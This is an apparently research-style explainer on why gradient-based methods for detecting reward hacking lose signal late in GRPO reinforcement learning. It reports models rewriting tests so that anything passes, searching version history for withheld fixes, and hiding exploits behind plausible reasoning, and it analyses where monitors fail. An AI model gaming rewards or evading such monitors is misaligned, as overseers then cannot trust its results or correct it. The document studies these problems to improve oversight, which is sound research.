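# Why gradient-based oversight signals weaken as reinforcement learning converges

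## Per-sample gradients and the oversight methods that read them

In reinforcement learning, one of the last stages in training a large language model, the model answers each prompt, often several times. A scoring rule grades the answers, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Each answer contributes to that change through a gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that gives the direction in which the answer moves the model. Some researchers now use these gradients for oversight, either by searching them for evidence of cheating that isn't visible in an answer's text or by steering the gradients of suspicious answers into a part of the network that they can delete afterwards. Training gradients tend to shrink as a model settles into its final behaviour, so the signal available to both methods may shrink too, at the point where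 the behaviour is most entrenched.

### Rollouts, rewards and reward hacking

The model under training is the *policy*. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. This probability is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens (words or fragments of words), each given the ones before it. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy, together with its reward. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from an automatic check that gives 1 if the answer matches or the tests pass and 0 if not.

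*Reward hacking* means earning reward through a flaw in the reward function without doing the intended task. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small programming environment, Countdown-Code, in which the flaw is easy to see. The model receives a list of integers and a target, and must find an arithmetic expression that uses each integer once and equals the target. It returns a solution function containing the expression and a test function that checks it. The environment gives full reward if the solution passes the test the model returned. An honest rollout finds the expression, but a hacking rollout gets the same reward by replacing the test with one that passes anything. The *hack rate* is the share of rollouts that are hacks.

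Current coding models still attempt to cheat. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent models 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM code repositories, with no network access and no trace of the later commits containing the official fixes. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway, in the version history, git's raw object store, or elsewhere on the disk.

An overseer who reads the commands will notice a search like that, but other hacks are harder to spot. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit reward hacking, where the model's written reasoning mentions the exploit, from implicit reward hacking, where the reasoning looks sound and conceals it. Implicit hacking is the main reason to examine more than the model's text. In one example, the correct answer to a maths problem, 6, appears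 in the prompt disguised as a problem number. The model writes out a plausible derivation of 6 without mentioning the problem number, but answers 5 when the hint is removed.

### From REINFORCE to GRPO

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic update as a product of two factors: the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely, and a number that answers "how good was it?". The oldest algorithm of this form is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, and its derivation takes two lines. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward J, the sum of π(y | x) R(x, y) over all responses y, where R is the reward. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, differentiating that sum gives

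∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

where E is the average over responses drawn from the policy and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Nobody can enumerate all responses, so the training system samples some and averages over those.

An average over a few samples is noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline b from the reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the standard proof. The extra term equals b times the average of ∇log π(y | x), and that average is the gradient of the total probability of all responses. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The proof requires only that b not depend on the particular response whose reward it is subtracted from. The difference A = R − b is called the *advantage* and measures how far a rollout's reward is above or below the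 baseline.

The baseline matters more for oversight than the proof implies. It doesn't change the expected update, but it can make each rollout's contribution vanish. When a policy passes every test, a baseline of 1 gives every rollout a weight of zero. Without a baseline, each rollout keeps a weight of 1, and the contributions cancel only on average.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as its baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or *GRPO*, does away with that network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, samples a group of G responses to the same prompt (64 in its experiments) and takes the group's mean reward as the baseline. It also divides by the group's standard deviation:

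Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. The mean includes rᵢ, which breaks the independence condition in the proof above, but the effect is small. Han and Hu point out that, without the division, the result differs from that of a baseline that excludes rᵢ only by the constant factor (G − 1)/G, which the learning rate absorbs.

Suppose two of eight rollouts on one prompt pass. The mean reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each passing rollout an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. These eight advantages sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, turns them into +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, they form a *zero-variance group*, and every advantage is zero.

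### Advantage times trajectory score

What does one rollout add to the update? Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, answer this for the common case in which the reward arrives only at the end of the response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is a sum over tokens as well. GRPO multiplies every term of that sum by the same advantage, because with a single reward at the end it has no basis for crediting one token more than another. The advantage therefore comes out of the sum, and rollout i contributes

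Aᵢ ψᵢ, where ψᵢ = ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

The vector ψᵢ is the *trajectory score*, the direction that would make the whole response more likely. The update for the prompt is the average of Aᵢ ψᵢ over the group.

This is the core of GRPO, but the original objective does more. It divides each response's term by its length, which only rescales the term, and clips updates that would move the policy too far from the version that produced the samples. It also adds a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. The penalty's gradient doesn't depend on reward, so a group with zero advantages can still move the parameters slightly. Mishra and colleagues leave the clipping and the penalty out of their analysis. When a grader scores each reasoning step separately, tokens in one response can have different advantages, so no single number factors out of the response's gradient.

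If one of the two passing rollouts in the earlier group of eight solved the puzzle and the other rewrote the test, they would still receive equal rewards, and so the same advantage of +0.75. Any difference between the hack and the honest solution in the update must therefore come from their trajectory scores, because the advantage sets only the sign and strength of each score's contribution.

The trajectory score also appears in ordinary supervised training, where the model learns to imitate a given text. The loss is the negative log-probability of the text, so its gradient for a response y is −ψ, which does not involve reward. *DeepSeekMath* covers both cases with one formula, in which a "gradient coefficient" multiplies the gradient of the log-probability. The coefficient is 1 for supervised fine-tuning, while for GRPO it is the advantage plus a term from the reference-model penalty.

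A response therefore has two gradients that an overseer might read, and discussions of "the gradient" often blur them:

- The *advantage-weighted gradient*, A ψ, is what the rollout contributes to the training update. It exists only relative to a reward and a baseline, and it is the zero vector whenever the advantage is zero.
- The *likelihood gradient*, −ψ, is the gradient of the ordinary language-modelling loss. An overseer can compute it for any response at any point in training, including responses from zero-variance groups.

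The likelihood gradient and the advantage-weighted gradient lie on the same line through parameter space. When the advantage is not zero, a comparison that ignores length, such as cosine similarity, gives results that differ at most in sign between the two. When the advantage is zero, the advantage-weighted gradient has no direction, but the likelihood gradient can still be computed.

### Three families of signal

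The first family of methods compares gradient directions across responses. GRIFT, from Wang and colleagues, does this with a *gradient fingerprint*, which is the gradient of a response's likelihood, reduced to far fewer dimensions and scaled to a fixed length so that similar responses cluster together. The hope is that a response that took its answer from a planted hint has a different gradient direction from one that worked the answer out, even when both read equally well.

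*Influence estimates* measure how much one training sample changed a chosen behaviour. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes the inner product of the sample's training gradient and the gradient of a target, such as the log-probability of a particular action. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the idea across several rounds of training. An overseer could use these estimates to learn which earlier rollouts taught the model to behave as it does, which the text of the final response doesn't show.

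*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that restricts which parameters a given sample can update. Ward and colleagues built a version for reinforcement learning, GRAFT, which sends the gradients of flagged rollouts only to an add-on module that developers delete after training. This gives an overseer some knowledge of where in the network a behaviour sits, and deleting the module may also remove related behaviour that nobody flagged.

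### The argument

The case against all these methods late in training runs as follows.

1. Overseers compute the signal from per-sample gradients.
2. Advantages multiply those gradients.
3. Advantages vanish as training converges.
4. What remains does not separate good behaviour from bad.
5. So the signal fails late in training.

In a zero-variance group, where every rollout gets the same reward, every advantage is exactly zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such a group adds nothing to the policy gradient, even though the grader's scores are valid. Advantages can also shrink before the policy reaches this state. Mishra and colleagues show that, without division by the standard deviation, the typical size of an advantage is proportional to the spread of rewards under the current policy, which goes to zero as the policy comes to pass a prompt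 every time or fail it every time. A policy that rewrites the test on every rollout gets the same rewards of 1 as one that solves every puzzle, so its advantages vanish too.

Premises 1 to 3 establish only that the signal shrinks. The argument also needs premise 4, because a small signal can still sort rollouts if the sorting depends on the signal's direction and that direction is preserved.

Influence estimates fit the premises most closely. Hu and colleagues use the gradient of the PPO objective as the training gradient, and each sample's advantage is a factor in it. When their target is the expected return, advantages appear in the target's gradient too. The score is then a product of these two gradients, so halving all the advantages reduces it to a quarter, other things equal. Premise 4 becomes a question about what an overseer can still learn from a ranking of very small scores.

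Gradient routing fits premises 2 and 3, since GRAFT routes the gradients of GRPO losses, which carry the advantage. It fits premise 1 only in part, because a monitor chooses which samples to route by reading the rollout's text rather than inspecting gradients. Premise 4 as stated doesn't apply to routing, since the monitor has already separated the samples. The corresponding worry is that late in training the remaining gradient will be too small to put a behaviour where the developers want it.

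Whether the argument applies to gradient fingerprints depends on which gradient they use. Premises 1 to 3 would apply to a method that compared the actual training contributions of rollouts. GRIFT uses the likelihood gradient, so premise 2 is false for it by construction, and vanishing advantages do not weaken its signal in that way. Only premise 4 could still apply, and it would need support unrelated to reward. That support could come from a policy that gives its response such high probability that the trajectory score itself shrinks, or from a hack rate so high that hardly any honest rollouts remain for comparison.

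## How advantages vanish in group-relative training

Premise 3 is that advantages vanish as training converges. When rewards are pass or fail, we can test this with elementary probability. Let p be the probability that a rollout on a given prompt earns a reward of 1, and let G be the number of rollouts in the group. GRPO produces a reward signal only when the group is *mixed*, with at least one pass and at least one failure.

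### The odds of a mixed group

All G rollouts pass with probability p^G, and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

A second formula gives the amount of variation in the rewards. If a group's mean reward is m, the variance of its 0-or-1 rewards is m(1 − m). Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, average this over all the groups that the policy might produce. The mean of m is p and the mean of m² is p² + p(1 − p)/G, which gives

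E[variance] = p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G

Both quantities peak at p = 0.5 and fall to zero at either end.

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 64 | Expected variance, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | > 0.99 | 0.219 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | > 0.99 | 0.079 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.042 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.009 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

The formulas are symmetric, so a prompt the policy passes 1% of the time has the same values as one it passes 99% of the time. Larger groups postpone the decline, but no group size helps when the pass rate p is exactly 0 or 1. Aphale and Liu also work out where zero-variance groups become the majority. For groups of eight, this happens when p is below 0.083 or, by symmetry, above 0.917. Each threshold is roughly 0.69/G from the nearer extreme, so doubling the group size G only halves that distance.

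The formulas apply to one prompt at a time. Using them with an average success rate over many prompts overestimates the share of mixed groups whenever the prompts differ in difficulty, sometimes by a lot. For example, if the policy always passes half of its prompts and never passes the other half, the average success rate is 0.5. The table gives a 99% chance of a mixed group at that rate, but no group is mixed.

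Success rates vary widely across real problem sets. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They applied the formula to each problem and found that 44% of groups of eight would have zero variance, as would 17% of groups of 64. When they drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts, they got 43%. About 11% of the problems had the same result on all 64 attempts. The agreement between 44% and 43% supports the formula, but the data come from one fixed model, so they don't show how the share of zero-variance groups changes during training.

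### With and without the division

A variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation. Advantages "vanish" in both, but in different ways.

In a group of eight with seven passes, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Before dividing by the standard deviation, each pass has an advantage of +0.125 and the one failure has −0.875. After dividing, each pass has about +0.38 and the failure about −2.65. The mean square of the divided advantages is exactly 1 in every mixed group, whatever the ratio of passes to failures. Under standard GRPO, the advantages in mixed groups therefore keep their typical size to the end of training, while the number of mixed groups declines.

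Under Dr. GRPO, the mean square of the advantages equals the reward variance, which in a group of eight is 0.25 with an even split and 0.11 with one failure. The typical advantage therefore shrinks as p approaches 1, but the fall in the number of mixed groups has a larger effect. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the expected variance drops by a factor of 25, because the chance of a mixed group drops by a factor of 13 and the variance within mixed groups halves.

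A single rollout's advantage can grow as the others shrink. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and compared the advantages at steps 0 and 240. They call the change "advantage contraction". Most rollouts ended up with small, non-negative advantages, while incorrect rollouts became rarer and had large negative ones.

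An overseer who looks for hacks among the largest advantage-weighted gradients can miss them once a policy has learned to hack a prompt reliably. If seven of eight rollouts pass by hacking, each of the seven has an advantage of +0.38, and the failed attempt has the largest weight. Early in training, one pass among seven failures has an advantage of +2.65, so if that pass is a hack, it has more weight than any other rollout in the group. According to *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the advantage of a rare success scales as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the pass rate, and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Hacks should therefore be easier to find this way when they first succeed on a hard prompt, although a large weight doesn't identify a rollout as a hack. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, stress that the size of the advantage depends only on how many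 rollouts passed and failed. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question has the same advantage as a reasoned answer in the same group.

The group's total update behaves differently again. Bay and Yearick derive it exactly for binary rewards. Let s₊ be the mean trajectory score of the passing rollouts, s₋ the mean trajectory score of the failing ones, and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Then

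- GRPO's update for the prompt is σ (s₊ − s₋)
- Dr. GRPO's update is σ² (s₊ − s₋)

Dividing by the standard deviation only partly compensates for a lopsided group. With seven passes out of eight, GRPO's multiplier on s₊ − s₋ is 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split. The mean-square advantage is 1 in both groups, but in the lopsided one the single failing rollout accounts for more of it, and the passing rollouts' weights add up to less. In Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the multiplier falls proportionally more, from 0.25 to 0.11. The result holds for the first update on freshly sampled rollouts, ignoring clipping and the reference-model penalty. It doesn't cover changes in the length of s₊ − s₋, which can shrink for reasons unrelated to reward.

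Hou (2026) points out in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that Adam, the usual optimiser, takes the same step if every gradient shrinks by a common factor, because it divides by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Training can therefore continue at full speed on small gradients. A detector that compares only gradient directions is also unaffected by a common factor. Neither can use a gradient of exactly zero, so zero-variance groups are a harder problem for oversight than small advantages.

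### Few directions within a group

As the spread of rewards shrinks, so does the gradient. Mishra and colleagues call this "Gradient Signal Decay," and they also examine the gradients' directions. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, making one more positive pushes the others down, so the update always contrasts rollouts with one another. How useful the gradients are for oversight depends on how many independent directions this contrast leaves.

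To measure this, they trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with groups of two, four and eight rollouts. Every 50 optimiser steps, they stacked the rollouts' gradient contributions in selected layers into a matrix with one row per rollout. They computed the matrix's *effective rank*, the square of the sum of its singular values divided by the sum of their squares. This is roughly the number of independent directions that carry a substantial part of the gradient. The effective rank was about 2 for every group size.

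This concentration is unsurprising for groups of two, since two rows can span at most two directions, but group size doesn't explain it for groups of eight. If it holds more widely, a method that compares advantage-weighted gradients within a group may have one direction that separates passes from failures and little else to separate hacks from honest passes. This is only plausible, because the experiment included no hacks, and two clusters need only one direction to separate them.

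The result is weak evidence for premise 3 in any case. The effective rank stayed near 2 throughout training. Mishra and colleagues expect it to fall as reward variance disappears, but leave a long-run measurement to future work. The effective rank also doesn't reflect the matrix's overall size, since halving every row leaves it unchanged. In a zero-variance group, every row is zero and the effective rank is undefined.

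It is also unclear why the rank is so low. The zero-sum constraint can't explain it alone, because it restricts the advantages but not the directions of the trajectory scores. An uneven split between passes and failures does reduce the rank. Suppose that the trajectory scores in a group all had the same length and were at right angles to one another. With k passes among G rollouts, the effective rank would then be 4k(G − k)/G, which is 8 for an even split of eight rollouts but 3.5 for seven passes and one failure. Reducing it further, to 2, requires the trajectory scores to overlap. Mishra and colleagues hypothesize that they do, because rollouts on the same prompt share much of their structure.

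### Zero-variance groups in training runs

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports data from the log of an ordinary GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8% produced zero-variance groups, and in those steps only the reference-model penalty guided the update. The share rose from 53.6% in the early stage of training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% in the late stage. Premise 3 predicts a rise, but this one is modest, and more than half of the steps already had no reward signal in the early stage. The published shares combine groups in which every response passed with groups in which every response failed, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from prompts that the policy had mastered.

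The share of rollouts that contribute no gradient differs a good deal between runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Momentum for Reasoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.7% under GRPO and 23.9% under Dr. GRPO, with the zero-advantage rate climbing over training in both. The two figures are close, as one would expect, because dividing by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO omits, can't turn a zero-variance group into a mixed one.

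*DAPO* (2025), which describes a large-scale training system tested on Qwen2.5-32B, reports that the number of prompts with every sampled answer correct kept increasing during training. This left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the batch's gradient smaller and noisier. The system uses dynamic sampling, which generates extra answers to replace the zero-variance groups. Bay and Yearick compared the logged curve with their formula's prediction for a population of prompts that becomes easier. The formula fitted well, with an R² of 0.92, but a generic levelling-off curve fitted better, at 0.98, so the data are consistent with the formula but don't confirm it. The curve also levelled off below 1, and some prompts kept producing mixed groups until the log ended.

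Bay and Yearick got a cleaner result in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, where the share of zero-variance groups rose toward 1 and matched the formula almost perfectly. However, each prompt had its own single parameter, so learning one prompt couldn't disturb another, as it can in a language model, where all prompts share parameters.

Hou's small experiment shows that the trend needn't run in one direction. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, on GSM8K with two random seeds and batches of 256 rollouts. With one seed, the number of rollouts in mixed groups fell from 184 in the first batch to 144 in the last. With the other, it rose from 112 to 168. Single batches are noisy, but the formula also predicts an increase during part of a normal run. Accuracy on sampled answers rose from a little over 20% to about 50%, and a prompt whose success rate moves from 0.2 to 0.5 becomes more likely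 to produce a mixed group. Premise 3 describes the end of a prompt's history, and a prompt that starts out hard must first pass through intermediate success rates, where the signal is strongest.

The signal can be as weak at the start of training as at the end. When Hou gave the same model a prompt format with no worked examples, it answered 0.08% of questions correctly. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight would contain no correct answers, and about 40 groups in a run of 6,400 would provide any signal. Adding three worked examples raised accuracy to 18.3%, enough for about 80% of groups to be mixed. *Max Out GRPO Signal* uses the term "dead zone" for problems that the policy almost never solves within a group.

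The highest zero-variance share reported for the middle of a run also comes from groups in which every answer fails. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked coding solutions for different lengths of time, then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps. In the version fine-tuned longest, for 5.8 passes through the data, the success rate fell from 0.187 at the start of GRPO to 0.020 by step 200. For p = 0.020 and groups of eight, the formula gives a zero-variance share of 85%.

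That 85% is calculated from an average over 40 test problems, not counted from the training log. If the training prompts had the same average success rate, the true share would probably be higher, because their difficulty would vary. Aphale and Liu describe the policy at this point as "effectively frozen", but its estimated chance of solving a test problem within ten attempts rose from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400.

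All-failed and all-passed groups both have zero advantages, but the missing signal matters more to an overseer in all-passed groups, which may consist largely of hacks. An all-failed group contains no rewarded hacks, so training reinforces no hack there and the overseer loses little without a signal.

### Five hacks and three honest solutions

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts on one Countdown-Code prompt. Five rewrite the test so that anything passes, and three find the correct expression. All eight earn a reward of 1, so the group's rewards have zero variance and every advantage is zero.

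An overseer who compares advantage-weighted gradients now has eight zero vectors, although the group is a fairly even mix of cheating and honest work. The reward saturated before the behaviour became uniform. *TRCA* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, sets the advantage to zero in such groups by convention. It notes that this implies only that final outcomes can't rank the rollouts, which may still have behaved differently.

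Chen and colleagues have some evidence that rollouts with equal rewards usually differ. For each rollout, they measured how much the written reasoning raised the model's probability of its own final answer. This increase varied between rollouts in more than 95% of zero-advantage batches. This is a weak test, since any variation at all counts, and they weren't looking for hacks. Still, it shows that zero reward variance is a poor proxy for identical behaviour.

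Replacing one of the honest solutions with a failure would bring the gradients back, but the hacks and the remaining honest solutions would still share the same advantage, +0.38. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) calls this the "reward symmetry" between hacking and legitimate solving. Its method breaks the symmetry by penalising rollouts that score high on an internal direction associated with hacking, before GRPO computes the group's statistics. In the group of five hacks and three honest solutions, a penalty that fell mainly on the hacks would make the rewards unequal and the advantages nonzero. But the information separating the rollouts would then come from the model's internal representations, not from the original reward.

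Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. No monitor can guarantee that it will detect hacks from the record of a training run alone, even if the record includes every prompt, response, reward, parameter and gradient. Nothing in the training process depends on which accepted responses are truly correct, so the record would have the same distribution whether all of them were correct or some were hacks. A monitor needs outside information, such as audits of some responses or a sound assumption about how hacks differ from correct responses. The limit applies to every method that reads gradients, and it holds from the first step of training, so it is separate from any decay of the signal.

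Would a policy stay at five hacks to three honest solutions? Moya and colleagues analyse an idealised version of training that follows the exact reward gradient, with no sampling noise and a fixed checker that accepts every correct response. Here p is the probability that the checker accepts a response, and q is the share of hacks among accepted responses. The expected reward depends only on p. The log-odds of a hack against a correct response change at the rate

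p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_C‖² ]

where s_H, s_C and s_N are the average trajectory scores of hacks, correct responses and rejected responses. The second term in the brackets is never negative. It reflects the fact that hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so hacks that are already common tend to become more so. The first term is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones, and it can be negative.

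The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single reward, and it multiplies everything else. As acceptance approaches 1, the mixture changes more and more slowly, provided the trajectory scores stay bounded. A policy that reaches near-perfect reward with five hacks for every three honest solutions can stay close to that ratio for a long time. The ratio can still shift, because an occasional failure produces a group with mixed rewards, which causes another small update.

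Hacks can also take over earlier. Moya and colleagues show that acceptance and the hacked share can rise together, and in their language-model experiment the reward rose while correctness fell. If the terms in the brackets are large and positive while p is still well below 1, most of the honest solutions may be gone by the time the advantages vanish. The advantages end at zero either way, but after an early takeover an overseer would find hardly any honest rollouts left for comparison, rather than a mixture still worth sorting.

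## What remains in a gradient when reward stops varying

"Decay" can mean three different things, each of which can happen without the others. Whether an overseer can still sort a mixture of hacks and honest solutions depends on which of them have occurred.

The simplest reason these signals weaken is that gradients get smaller. Under Dr. GRPO, for example, multiplying every reward by 0.01 divides the length of every advantage-weighted gradient by 100 without changing its direction.

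The gradient's direction can also become unstable, changing greatly from one step to the next. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each step's gradient with the optimiser's momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning but −0.007 in reinforcement learning, about what two random vectors would give in so many dimensions. The reinforcement learning runs still learned well, and plain gradient descent, which keeps no running average, generally matched the standard optimiser. This suggests that each batch's gradient was useful for that batch, even though it hardly resembled the previous ones. These gradients are averages over batches of different prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gradient of one kind of rollout is stable.

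Finally, gradients can lose information about which behaviour produced them. GRIFT scales every fingerprint to length 1, so the fingerprints can't shrink, but Wang and colleagues report that it detected hacks less well once more than 90% of responses were hacks. They attribute this to the clustering step, which favours groups of similar size, so the fingerprints may have kept more information than the detector could use.

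Premise 4 is a claim about lost information, not about size or stability.

### Confident policies have short trajectory scores

Premise 2 blames the advantage for the shrinkage, but trajectory scores also shrink by themselves as a policy grows confident. At each position, the network computes a raw number, or *logit*, for every possible token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If the policy chooses token a, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is

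e_a − π

where e_a is the vector with a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere, and π is the vector of probabilities. Its squared length is 1 − 2π_a + Σπ_b², where the sum runs over all tokens b. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) obtains the same expression for the size of a policy-gradient step, with the advantage and the learning rate as extra factors. Averaging over the tokens that the policy might choose gives

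E‖e_a − π‖² = 1 − Σπ_b²

This formula doesn't include the reward, so likelihood gradients shrink as well as advantage-weighted ones. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) shows that the entropy of the distribution is at least as large as the right-hand side, so a policy with very low entropy must have small score vectors on average.

With only two possible tokens, the numbers are as follows.

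| Probability of the common token | Expected squared length | Length if the common token is chosen | Length if the rare token is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 1.40 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.0014 | 1.41 |

Nearly all of the remaining gradient comes from low-probability samples. When the policy chooses one token with probability 0.99, the rare token accounts for 99% of the gradient's expected squared length, although the policy chooses it only 1% of the time.

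In the earlier group of five hacks and three honest solutions, suppose that a single token decides whether a rollout rewrites the test, and that the policy's probability of hacking is also 5/8. The score at that token then has length 0.53 for a hack and 0.88 for an honest solution, and the two point in exactly opposite directions. Equal rewards don't change these scores, so likelihood gradients still separate the two behaviours, and Premise 4 is false for them here. If the probability of hacking later rises to 99%, the score's length falls to 0.014 for a hack and rises to 1.40 for the rare honest solution.

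In real policies, the decision to hack could be spread over many tokens, and an implicit hack might contain no token that openly marks the choice.

The calculation so far covers only gradients with respect to the logits, but detectors use gradients with respect to the network's weights. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) extend it to earlier layers in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They prove that the size of one token's gradient with respect to any layer's activations lies between two multiples of 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. The multiples depend on how much each layer can stretch or shrink a signal, so the bounds may be loose. But when they measured the gradient norm over all parameters in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model during GRPO training on logic puzzles, it was roughly proportional to 1 − π.

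Yang and colleagues also updated the model using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25. Token probabilities changed in much the same way as in a full update. High-probability tokens even moved more than they did when the update used only tokens above 0.75. A policy's routine behaviour can therefore shift largely as a side effect of updates on low-probability tokens. If the routine behaviour is a hack, its tokens will contribute little to the gradient.

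*Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, proves that the gradient of a reward objective with a penalty for diverging from the reference model vanishes as the policy's entropy approaches zero. The theorem is a poor fit for the end of a long run because it assumes that the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities stays within a fixed bound for every response. Under that bound, the policy can become nearly deterministic only if the reference model already was.

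### Gradient norms over a training run

Zhou and colleagues measured the gradient norms of individual rollouts during their GRPO run on MATH. At each checkpoint, they sampled 20 responses to each of 100 fixed validation questions per difficulty level.

| | Step 0 | Step 60 | Step 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean norm, easiest level | 5.26 | 2.84 | 2.26 |
| Median norm, easiest level | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
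| Largest norm, easiest level | 1,723 | 194 | 21 |
| Mean norm, hardest level | 5.60 | 5.06 | 2.19 |
| Median norm, hardest level | 2.95 | 2.57 | 2.08 |
| Largest norm, hardest level | 214 | 876 | 12 |

The means fell by more than half, but the medians fell by only 16% and 29%. The means dropped mostly because a few very large gradients disappeared, and a typical rollout kept most of its gradient. Over the same 240 steps, the policy's average confidence, roughly the typical probability of a token in its responses, rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the easiest questions and from 0.69 to 0.86 on the hardest. Confidence rose for both correct and incorrect responses.

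It is unclear whether these norms include the advantage. If they did, any question the policy answered correctly all 20 times should have contributed norms of zero, apart from any penalty term, but the smallest norm at any checkpoint was 0.48. That suggests the norms measure something closer to the likelihood gradient. If so, they are evidence that trajectory scores declined moderately in one run, which ended with the policy still far from fully confident.

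### Normalising the vector

One way to correct for short gradients is to scale each one to length 1. This works in the two-token example, where the scaled vectors for a hack and an honest solution are exact opposites at any probability below 1.

A real trajectory score, though, is a sum over hundreds of tokens, and a detector scales only the total. Suppose each rollout contains the deciding token and ten incidental choices of wording, each between two equally likely options, and that all eleven contributions are at right angles to one another. With hacking at 5/8, the deciding token's component of a hack's unit vector has length 0.23. With hacking at 99%, it has length 0.006 and nearly all of the vector reflects wording, so normalising restores the vector's length but not the share of it that identifies the behaviour. A rare honest solution still has a component of 0.53.

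Premise 4 could plausibly become true of hacks in this way even without vanishing advantages. But the illustration uses invented numbers, and a detector with enough labelled examples could learn to ignore the wording.

Scaling also enlarges errors. Because the expected trajectory score under the policy is zero, the average of a finite sample of likelihood gradients on one prompt consists entirely of sampling noise. Once scaled to length 1, that average looks like any other direction. Scaling cannot recover a gradient lost to rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, a probability of 0.999 rounds to 1, so a system that stored probabilities in this format would compute a gradient of zero for that token's logit.

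Scaling also can't recover the advantage-weighted gradients of a zero-variance group, which are zero even in exact arithmetic. *ExTra* (2026) proves that they stay zero for any model parameters, so reusing the same rollouts in later updates doesn't help either.

### What still moves the parameters

The only gradient that can remain in a zero-variance group comes from the reference-model penalty, usually called the *KL penalty* (after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are). For each token, Zhou and colleagues give its contribution as

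−β (1 − π_ref/π) ∇log π

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. If the policy has made a token more likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty pushes its probability down. If the policy has made it less likely, the penalty pushes it back up.

If the probability of hacking at the deciding token is again 5/8, and the reference model hacked only 1% of the time, the factor in front of ∇log π is about −0.98β for a hack and +1.64β for an honest solution. The scores, ∇log π, also point in opposite directions for the two, so both contributions point towards less hacking. A detector that compares the directions of these gradients could not distinguish hacks from honest solutions at this token.

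The total gradient in a zero-variance group therefore measures drift from the reference model, not the response to reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses 512 rollouts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to identify MATH problems with zero reward variance, and reports that the KL penalty dominates the policy update on them. Drift could still interest an overseer because learning a hack moves the policy away from the reference model, but learning an honest skill also moves it away.

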